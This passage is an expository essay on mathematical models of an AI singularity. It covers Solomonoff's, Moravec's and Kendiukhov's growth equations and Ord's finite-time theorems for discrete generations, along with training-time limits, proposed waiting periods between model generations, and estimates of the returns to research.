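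Solomonoff's own model includes the human researchers and the money spent on machines. Let *c* be the size of the whole research community, counting the humans as 1, and let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers.

dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = gc

In the equation for *c*, the community grows as fast as the money can buy machines. In the equation for *x*, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. The constant *g* is 0.173 a year, which makes *x* double every four years when only humans are at work. Combining the two equations gives:

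dc/dt = R + g(c² − 1)/2

Once *c* is large, the c² term dominates, so the model behaves like the power law with *p* = 2 and has a singularity for any positive amount of spending.

An *R* of 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists have. Solomonoff published three dates for the singularity, and Sandberg's survey repeats them. Integrating the equation directly shows that all three are slightly too late.

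| Spending (*R*) | Solomonoff's date | Date from direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The error is only five to seven weeks and doesn't affect the argument. The spending matters little, since cutting it a hundredfold makes the singularity take less than five times as long to arrive.

To estimate a date for the singularity, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion that year but only $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 would put the singularity at about 2036. He added that "infinity is a bit high" but thought at least a hundredfold growth very likely by then. In his equation, the community takes almost ten years to grow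 tenfold and about one more year to grow tenfold again. It then passes every finite level in the last six weeks.

The model's weakest assumption is that each halving of cost takes the same amount of research. Thorstad's figures for chips, where research became eighteen times less productive, suggest that it doesn't. Solomonoff recognised that the steady fall in costs was the critical part of his equations and depended on technologies nobody had discovered yet. But he also suspected that he had underrated large machines. A machine with twice the capacity might do more than twice as much science, because its parts can share ideas far more fully than two people can by talking.

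### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) treated knowledge and computing speed as separate quantities. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor, which makes speed an exponential function of knowledge. For example, a better algorithm might halve the work, or a better circuit might double the number of components that fit in a given space.

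If a constant number of people produce the knowledge, it grows steadily and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed reaches infinity in a finite time. This also happens if people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them, which Moravec thought was the most realistic case.

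In this mixed case, the early years look almost exactly like Moore's law. Suppose speed doubles every 18 months while people do nearly all the work. Six and a half years before the singularity, computers are only 5% faster than Moore's law predicts. About two years before it, they are 58% faster.

Moravec thought his first assumption was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. If total computing power is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If the power of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge, and knowledge again reaches infinity in a finite time. This surprised Moravec, who had expected such a modest assumption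 to give milder growth.

Two feedback effects can together produce a singularity even if neither would alone. In Kendiukhov's example, economic output and AI each grow at a rate proportional to the two multiplied together. If either stayed fixed, the other would grow exponentially. When both grow, they become infinite in a finite time, even if the engineers' ability never improves.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) examines the borderline by writing the exponent as (n+1)/n. Starting with *A* and *k* both equal to 1, the singularity occurs at time *n*. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1, an exponent of 1.1 at time 10, and an exponent of 1.001 at time 1,000. The singularity comes later as the exponent approaches 1, but it disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

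He then tried growth rates that rise faster than *A* but more slowly than any power of *A* above 1. When he multiplied *A* by 1 + log *A*, the result was doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. This is far faster than ordinary exponential growth but has no singularity. When he squared the logarithmic factor, growth again reached infinity in a finite time.

Moravec discussed these equations with Kurzweil and Vinge. Kurzweil thought it hard to justify a power greater than 1, and preferred growth proportional to A log A. He argued that the internet's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of its size. Multiplying that value by the number of users gives A log A. He also found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

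That second argument doesn't favour *A* log *A* over a power law, because doubly exponential growth would also soon exceed whatever a finite world can hold. The network argument is better, but it concerns how much people value a network, while the equation needs to describe how fast knowledge produces more knowledge. Ord's version is more relevant. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each gets slightly more done when there are more colleagues to learn from, total progress could be proportional to *A* log *A*. But Ord adds that this balance is easy to upset, for example if ideas get harder to find.

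An earlier model of Kurzweil's also gives doubly exponential growth. It assumes that the resources available for computing grow exponentially, regardless of knowledge. Sandberg asks why better knowledge wouldn't increase those resources too, and argues that any such feedback would produce a singularity. This is right if the resources rise with any positive power of knowledge, however small. If they rise only with its logarithm, growth remains doubly exponential.

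### When machines replace the engineers

Kendiukhov's main model has two stages. At first, human engineers design the machines, and AI improves at a percentage rate proportional to the engineers' intelligence. Human intelligence stays the same, so growth is exponential. When AI reaches the human level, it takes over the engineering. Its percentage growth rate is then proportional to its own intelligence, which gives the power law with *p* = 2.

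Kendiukhov uses processor performance as a rough measure of AI and assumes it doubles every 18 months. He sets human intelligence at 100 times the starting level of AI, because a median estimate of the brain's computing speed was about 100 times that of a leading supercomputer. On these figures, AI reaches the human level 9.97 years after 2019 and becomes infinite 2.16 years later, in roughly 2031.

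He describes the numbers as an illustration. Published estimates of the brain's speed ranged from about 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second. Each tenfold increase in the gap between people and machines adds about five years to the first stage, so the highest estimate would give a total of about 42 years. The lowest estimate would mean the supercomputer had already passed the brain. The second stage lasts 2.16 years regardless of the gap, because its length depends only on how fast AI was improving at the handover.

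A bigger uncertainty is how progress depends on the engineer's intelligence. We can't learn this from first-stage data, because the engineers' intelligence doesn't change during that stage. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, AI grows doubly exponentially after the handover and never reaches a singularity. Kendiukhov notes that evidence could come earlier if AI begins to speed up its own development before it reaches the human level.

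He also added random fluctuations to the second stage. In one set of simulations, growth would have exploded after 25 periods without the fluctuations. With them, some runs exploded after about 26 periods, others after 85 or 180, and some had not exploded when the simulation ended at 200. Large fluctuations also made hyperbolic growth look exponential.

### A test for any growth equation

Ord gives a test that works for any equation in which the speed of growth depends only on the current level of capability:

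dA/dt = f(A)

If capability *A* grows at a rate of *f(A)* per year, a small gain dA takes dA/*f(A)* years. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/*f(A)*. A singularity occurs exactly when *f(A)* is positive at every level from the start upwards and this integral is finite. The integral then equals the number of years until the singularity.

For *f(A)* = *A*, the integral up to any level grows with the logarithm of that level. For A log A, it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm, which is extremely slow but has no upper limit, so there is no singularity. For A(log A)^2, the integral approaches a finite value. In the table, all three curves start at *e* (about 2.7), where they grow at the same speed.

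| Level | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A log A | dA/dt = A(log A)^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 5.9 years | 1.9 years | 0.86 years |
| A million | 12.8 years | 2.6 years | 0.93 years |
| 10^100 | 229 years | 5.4 years | 0.996 years |
| Infinity | Never | Never | 1 year |

With A log A, a machine that started at exactly 1 would never improve, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. This is why Ord needs *f(A)* to stay positive. A machine also stops improving if *f(A)* falls to zero at some higher level, however fast it was improving before.

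A growth rate proportional to A log A gives super-exponential growth without a singularity, which is impossible under the power law. Multiplying this rate by log(log A) gives triply exponential growth, and each further nested logarithm adds another level of exponentials. None of these rates produces a singularity, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 does.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* uses the same integral and calls it the Osgood integral, after the mathematician William Osgood. Kendiukhov also derived it, and wrote that no single function marks the boundary, but that the integral is finite if the growth rate rises faster than *A* raised to some power above 1. Growth at the rate *A*(log *A*)^2 also reaches infinity in a finite time, even though that rate rises more slowly than any such power.

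If the growth equation must be a power law and *p* could be anything, the chance that real growth falls between the exponential and the singular kinds is zero, because even exponential growth requires *p* to be exactly 1. Ord replies that this conclusion comes mostly from assuming a power law. If the form of the equation is unknown, A log A deserves some probability, though the range between exponential and singular growth remains narrow as long as growth is continuous.

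### Why measurements can't settle it

Measurements always cover a limited range of capability, which adds only a finite time to the integral. Whether the total is finite therefore depends on how growth behaves at levels nobody has reached. For example, if growth is proportional to the square of capability up to a level of 1,000 but only proportional to capability above that, there is no singularity. Growth could also look exponential up to 1,000 and then become steep enough to produce one.

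Even a growth rate that keeps rising isn't enough to reach infinity in a finite time. Ord considers a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on. If the pattern continued forever, growth would be super-exponential but have no singularity.

The local growth exponent, which is the percentage by which growth speeds up when capability rises by 1%, can be measured. For A log A, it is about 1.14 at a capability level of a thousand and 1.07 at a million. It always stays above 1, but this equation has no singularity. A(log A)^2 does have a singularity, and its local exponent is about 1.14 at a level of a million. An estimate of 1.14 could therefore come from either equation, and real measurements of AI are rarely precise enough to tell 1.14 from 1.

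*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* is more optimistic and proposes that companies estimate the exponent from records of power, bandwidth and benchmark scores, and treat a sustained value above 1 as evidence of a runaway. Ord agrees that it is some evidence. But the paper's theorem requires the exponent to stay above 1 by a fixed margin at every higher level, which no company can observe in advance. The paper also mistakenly claims that no rescaling of the benchmark losses changes the exponent. For example, a quantity that grows exponentially has an exponent of 1, but its logarithm grows linearly and has an exponent of 0.

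Whether there is a singularity at all depends much less on the scale. If capability passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. The choice between a measure and its logarithm, which mattered so much in the dispute between Chalmers and Thorstad, makes no difference here. It does affect how steep the growth looks as the singularity approaches. In Moravec's model with computers alone, knowledge is the logarithm of speed. If knowledge starts at zero a year before the singularity, it has reached only about 17 one second before it.

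METR's time-horizon data do little to settle which kind of growth AI is following. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* proposed a curve on which the time horizon becomes infinite in the near future. But it fitted the hyperbola and the exponential by different methods, and the exponential fits better when both use the same method. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compared four other curves, using models up to GPT-5.2. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. AI reaches a time horizon of 125 years in about July 2032 on the exponential curve, in December 2029 on one super-exponential curve, and almost never on a curve that levels off. The analysis also tried a curve with a singularity, but the data barely moved the estimated date of the singularity from the one implied by the analyst's starting assumptions.

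Forecasts can therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of growth. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* examines a setting in the AI Futures model, a forecasting tool, that controls how much progress each doubling of the time horizon takes compared with the last. At 0.92, each doubling takes 92% as much progress as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 12.5 times as much as the first. With the model's default settings, superintelligence is then forecast for July 2034. At 1, every doubling takes the same amount of progress, so infinitely many would take infinite progress, and superintelligence is forecast for after 2045.

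The case for a value below 1 is that AI will eventually be able to do any task a person can, however long, with a success rate above 80%, so its time horizon at that success rate would be infinite. According to the essay, however, long tasks fail both because some steps are too hard and because some go wrong by chance. Greater intelligence may remove the hard steps. But if each step keeps even a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal mistake, the success rate falls below 80% after about 2,200 steps, and the time horizon stays finite.

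Even an infinite time horizon wouldn't have to mean infinite intelligence. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite when the machine is perfectly reliable. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of tasks in METR's test, but it could still be slow or poor at other kinds of work.

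## What changes when each generation takes time to make?

Real machines improve in separate generations, not continuously. A chip can't help design its successor until a factory has made it, and a half-trained AI model isn't much use as a researcher, so the old machines do the research and design until the new ones are ready.

If every generation takes at least some fixed time to make, even a microsecond, only finitely many can be finished by any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total on that date is also finite, however large the gains are.

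The table shows how this affects the power law with *p* = 2, starting at *A* = 1 with *k* = 0.5 a year. In the last two columns, the machines' speed stays constant during each round, and the whole gain comes at the end.

| Time | Continuous growth | Monthly rounds | Yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 18 months | 4.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | Infinite | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| 30 months | – | About 88,000 | 2.6 |
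| 5 years | – | A number with nearly four billion digits | 324 |

With monthly rounds, capability never becomes infinite, though it would be enormous by the fifth year. Ord points out that this rule produces doubly exponential growth when applied in separate steps. Even if each round instead added e^A, capability would grow as a tower of exponentials that gained a level every round, without reaching a singularity.

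The smooth curve approximates the monthly rounds well for about a year, because each round adds only a little (4% at the start). By the time capability reaches 10, a round adds 42% and the curve is no longer a good approximation. So a continuous model is fair as long as each doubling takes many rounds. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The feedback howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, but people often can't hear the steps. Progress inside an AI company may be smooth for the same reason, since staff and agents make many small changes. It stops being smooth once the doubling time falls to about the length of a round.

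### When infinitely many generations fit

Generation times don't have to stay above a minimum, at least on paper. In Solomonoff's schedule they halve every round, and infinitely many rounds fit into four years. Ord proves exactly when this sort of thing can happen. Let *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on be the lengths of the rounds, and let each round add some amount to capability. There is a singularity if, and only if, both of these are true:

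- The generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up without limit.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. The second is the boundlessness condition.

If the times of the rounds add up without limit, only finitely many rounds end before any given date, so capability on that date is finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability never gets past that total, however many rounds there are. Now suppose the times have a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Then for any level of capability, some round takes capability past that level, and that round ends before the total time is up. Capability therefore passes every level before a fixed date.

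Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability by 2^A. In the second, the *n*th round takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 years, and adds only 1/*n* to capability. Both start with a capability of 1. After four rounds, or about 25 months, capability is a number with 620 digits in the first example and about 3.1 in the second.

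Only the second case, with the power 1.01, has a singularity. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 together come to more than a half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. With the power 1.01, the sum is about 100.6, so capability passes every finite level before year 101. But a year before the singularity, after about 10^200 generations, capability is still only about 460.

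A growth curve can get steeper because each round of improvement adds more or because each round takes less time. Ord's theorem shows that, when the rounds are separate steps, only shorter rounds can make the slope infinite by a fixed date. Larger gains still matter indirectly, since a faster machine may finish its round sooner. Suppose each round's length is inversely proportional to the speed of the machines doing the work. Moravec noticed that there is no singularity if the *n*th generation is *n* times as fast as the first, but there is one if it is *n*² times as fast. In the second case, all the rounds together take only about 1.64 times as long as the first round.

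The theorem assumes that each round starts when the last one ends, but companies start work on the next model before the current one is finished. Ord therefore also considers equations in which growth today depends on capability at some earlier time. If that delay is fixed, capability can grow super-exponentially but never reach a singularity. Over any stretch of time no longer than the delay, growth depends only on levels of capability reached before the stretch began. Those levels are finite, so capability is still finite at the end, and the same is true of each later stretch. The argument holds only if every route by which gains feed back into research has a minimum delay. One route whose delay shrank to zero fast enough might be sufficient for a singularity.

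### Designing and building

Each generation takes the time to design it plus the time to produce it, so the total time for all generations is finite only if the design times and the production times each add up to a finite total. The following example illustrates the theorem with invented numbers.

Suppose the first new machine takes 12 months to design and 6 months to build. Each generation is twice as fast as the last, so design time halves each time. Building time also halves in one version of the example and stays at 6 months in the other.

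| Generations completed | Building time also halves | Building always takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| 2 | Month 27 | Month 30 |
| 3 | Month 31.5 | Month 39 |
| 5 | Month 34.9 | Month 53.3 |
| 10 | Month 35.96 | Month 84 |
| 20 | 90 seconds before month 36 | Month 144 |

If building times halve with each generation, infinitely many generations fit into 36 months. If every generation takes 6 months to build, design still never takes more than 24 months in total, but building time keeps adding up. Each generation soon takes barely more than 6 months and doubles the machines' speed, so growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about six months. By month 36, when capability would have passed every finite level if building times had halved, only two generations are complete and the machines are four times as fast as at the start.

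Building can even get faster forever without producing a singularity. Suppose the first machine takes 6 months to build, the second 3, the third 2, and the *n*th 6/*n*. By month 84 the machines would complete more than 12,000 generations instead of ten. Capability would grow doubly exponentially but remain finite on every date.

Automated design alone can't produce a mathematical singularity if factories take a fixed time to build each generation. Adding automated production, the second part of the singularity's definition, doesn't guarantee one either, because a factory could run entirely without people and still need six months. A mathematical singularity depends on whether removing people lets building times keep falling towards zero.

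These times can't fall that far under known physics. If design and build times both halve with each generation, the 50th generation has to design and build its successor in 84 nanoseconds, during which light travels about 25 metres.

### How short can a round get?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Feedback loops vary widely in length. A loop in which an AI system rewrites its scaffold (the program that manages a model's steps and tools) takes seconds, while one that improves pretraining takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades.

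Training is the best-documented part of each round. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent 15 days training GPT-3 (published in 2020) and 95 days training GPT-4 (2023). Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 days, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 89, and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 90. Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Training has been getting longer because a longer run gets more computing out of the same chips.

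A training run can also be too long, because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and overtake one that started earlier. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months stop being worthwhile at recent rates of progress. That is roughly how long improvements in chips and algorithms together take to make a dollar of training 2.7 times as effective. By the same reasoning, if progress were ten times as fast, the limit would be about 26 days. Faster progress would therefore push companies towards shorter runs, if they had a way to shorten them.

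Before a model's final training run, companies experiment at several scales, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Faster researchers can plan an experiment sooner, but they still have to wait for its result.

For hardware, later rounds may take longer than earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the time between starting a computing project and using the finished system grows with the size of the project. Chip factories take years to build. A singularity requires each generation to arrive faster than the last, but a loop that needs a bigger data centre or a new kind of factory for each generation would slow down, at least until robots can build much faster than people do.

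An agent might improve its own scaffold thousands of times in a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. Such a loop comes closer to meeting the theorem's condition on time but probably fails its condition on gains. Lithography has more room for improvement, but each round takes far too long. A singularity needs a process, or a combination of processes, that meets both conditions.

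Governments could also impose a minimum time between generations. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that AI law include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He suggests requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, is trying a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

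If every improvement had to go through such a wait, there could be no singularity, but the effect on the near future is much smaller. Using the AI Futures model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. During each wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

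In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise absurdly small. He imagines that Claude needs only six more generations once recursive self-improvement takes off, and six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks. A minimum generation time matters enormously in the theorem, which covers infinitely many generations, but it may hardly matter over six.

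A legal minimum also needs to define a generation, since companies save many versions of a model during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes applying the rule as soon as any saved version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Each version would then have to wait before anyone could use it for more than safety tests, but its training could continue. Blocking that training as well would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

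### Does every improvement need a new training run?

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining slows the acceleration of software progress but doesn't stop it. The paper addresses the concern that if each generation of AI needs, for example, a three-month training run, software progress can't speed up much.

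The argument assumes that AI does all the software research. Its central estimate, which is very rough, is that software has to double in quality about five times before research goes twice as fast. The whole cycle goes twice as fast only if training does too. A company can use a sixth doubling to train an equally smart model with half the computing, in half the time, rather than to train a smarter one. The cycle then halves in length after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the need to retrain raises the number to two.

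Forethought also ran simple spreadsheet models, in which software capability goes to infinity. The table shows how many months that takes after AI automates the research.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Here retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, far more than a 20% increase. This is mainly because the spreadsheets begin with software already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, while training is still slow. In the 20% calculation, companies have been shortening their training runs all along. In the versions with retraining, half the computing power also goes to training, leaving only half for research.

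All of these results depend on being able to shorten training indefinitely. The 20% estimate assumes that companies can split the work across enough chips at once, and Forethought accepts that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't. Ord expects training times to reach a fixed minimum. The two positions are compatible, because progress can speed up for years while training runs shrink from three months to one month to a week, even though a minimum would stop this process from reaching infinity. The spreadsheets reach infinity partly because they treat retraining as continuous, so that each new algorithm immediately improves a run already under way.

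Some improvements don't need a new training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that developers apply to a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools, giving it better prompts or a better scaffold, and having it produce several answers and choose the best. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning, which is brief extra training, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

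That makes very short rounds possible, but the gains may not continue. A model that learns to use a web browser, for example, gets a large benefit, but only once. The review compared separate techniques and didn't test whether an AI system could keep inventing new ones for the same model. If it can't, the quick improvements after each training run will reach a limit that only the next run can raise.

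Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining its next model gives some idea of how much progress depends on pretraining runs. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The forecast mostly reflects the model's assumptions about how much that other research contributes.

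The need for new data could also slow progress. An AI system that needed millions of examples of people doing every job might wait years for somebody to collect them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this applies to today's data-hungry algorithms, and that a software explosion would produce better ones first. The essay still predicts that data will slow progress.

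### From human speed to machine speed

With a minimum generation time, an intelligence explosion would probably look like a change from one exponential to a faster one. Ord describes four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. Generation times fall towards machine speed, so the growth rate rises and growth is super-exponential.
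3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches an upper limit, and growth slows to a plateau.

The third phase is exponential only if each round improves capability by a constant percentage. If each round adds a constant amount, growth becomes linear. If the percentage gains keep rising, growth remains super-exponential even though the rounds have stopped getting shorter.

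The example with six-month building times goes through the second phase and into the third. Its first five doublings take 18, 12, 9, 7.5 and 6.75 months. Someone who had seen only the first three could easily draw a curve in which the doubling time reached zero a few years later. By the fifth, it is fairly clear that the doubling times are levelling off near six months, but only because the example has no noise. Ord notes that the growth rate rises more slowly towards the end of the second phase, so a curve that fitted the beginning well would overestimate later growth.

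A shrinking doubling time therefore doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. The doubling time in a given round is

D = T / log₂(new capability / old capability)

where *T* is the generation time. A round that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a round that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If the gains grow fast enough, the doubling time can fall all the way to zero while every round still takes two years, and there is no singularity.

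Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These reports would help show whether a falling doubling time came from shorter generations or larger gains. They wouldn't show the minimum generation time, and no company could distinguish generation times that shrink as 1/*n* from those that shrink as 1/*n*^1.01.

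The phases apply only if there is an intelligence explosion. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause one, but that even a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. Work on new capabilities might speed up more than work on safety. Each new model could be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. And a company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

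Laws and institutions would have to keep up with all this while still changing at their usual speed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that there would be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. If a parliament took two years to pass a law, the machines it was written for would be twenty years out of date by the time it passed.

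## Do returns to research rise or fall as machines improve?

In most fields, returns to research fall as a technology improves, because each gain takes more work than the one before. A singularity is still possible, because when machines do the research, every improvement also adds to the supply of research labour. The outcome depends on whether that labour grows faster than the difficulty of the work. For AI software, estimates differ on which grows faster, and few are precise enough to settle the question.

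Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two copies. The next doubling takes more papers, but there are now two copies to write them. In the table, each doubling needs either three times or one and a half times as many papers as the last.

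| Doubling | Copies at work | Papers needed, if they triple | Months | Papers needed, if they rise by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Progress can speed up even if ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling needs more papers than the last. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, progress speeds up, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. If each needs exactly twice as many, progress continues at a steady pace, and if each needs three times as many, it slows down.

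The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, *r* is about 0.6 if the number of papers triples each time capability doubles, and about 1.7 if it rises by half.

### The idea-production equation

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ sets their overall productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because some researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

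The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). If β is 1, the same number of researchers produces half the percentage growth once technology doubles.

If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. If the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage rate, technology's growth rate eventually settles at λ/β times that rate. This ratio is *r*, so economists can estimate *r* by dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the research effort behind it.

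Now suppose machines do all the research. Let *C* be the computing power they run on, and let *A* be the amount of research that each unit of computing power can do. The supply of labour is then L = CA. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If *C* stays fixed, this is the power law with growth exponent *p* = 1 + λ − β. Growth reaches a singularity in finite time if *p* > 1, or equivalently if λ > β. Since β is positive, this is equivalent to *r* = λ/β > 1.

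The table shows how *r* and *p* can differ. Each row starts with *A* at 1 and growing at 50% a year.

| λ | β | Returns to research (*r*) | Growth exponent (*p*) | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Year 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | Year 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | Year 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |

An estimate of *r* therefore shows whether the model has a singularity, but not when it would come. Readers also need to check what *r* stands for in each paper, since Ord uses it for the growth exponent, not returns. In the table's setting, a growth exponent of 2 would mean a singularity in year 2, but returns of 2 could mean year 4, 8 or 20.

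Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in the quantity of labour, not in intelligence. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but they are no cleverer than before. He suggests treating the model as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent.

### Estimates from past research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the usual baseline, puts *r* at about 0.32 for the whole American economy, so research effort has to grow by about 3% for every 1% of productivity growth. A replication in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives a lower figure, 0.25. If such an economy automated all its research with a fixed number of machines, its growth would slow.

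Chips look very different. The eighteen-fold rise in research effort that Thorstad cited is a little over four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period, which makes *r* about 5. Forethought similarly estimates *r* at about 7 for computing hardware historically and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though it says these figures may be somewhat too high. So returns in a field can stay far above 1 even as ideas become much harder to find.

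Software is the closest comparison for AI research. Epoch AI's figures come from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's (2024) survey of estimation methods, and Forethought adds a rough estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | What improved | How they measured effort | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Computing time needed for a given strength | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Efficiency of the software | Authors publishing in the field | 1.1 |
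| Computer vision | Computing needed for training | Authors publishing in the field | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | Authors publishing in the field | 1.6 |
| Logic-problem solvers | Efficiency of the software | Authors publishing in the field | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | Efficiency on large datasets | American programming jobs and computing degrees | About 4 |

Epoch AI trusts the chess figure most. Stockfish, the chess program, is open source, and its developers estimate how many Elo points each change adds. Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time that would have given the same improvement. It could also see how many tests the developers ran each day. The figure's standard error is 0.15, so the 95% range, roughly 0.5 to 1.1, includes the threshold.

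The next four estimates each use a single average growth rate for the software, so it is impossible to check how well the model fits. The range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. Some of the figures also measure the wrong kind of progress. The feedback loop depends on AI that takes less compute to run, but the computer vision figure measures progress in training and the reinforcement learning figure measures progress in using data. Epoch AI concludes that a singularity from software alone is possible but that the evidence for it isn't strong.

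Forethought is more optimistic about growth. It argues that the measured gains leave out improvements made after training, which could as much as double *r*, and new abilities, which could plausibly double it again. Its best guess for *r* is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if computing hardware stops growing. These adjustments are educated guesses, and they are as large as the differences between most of the fields in the table.

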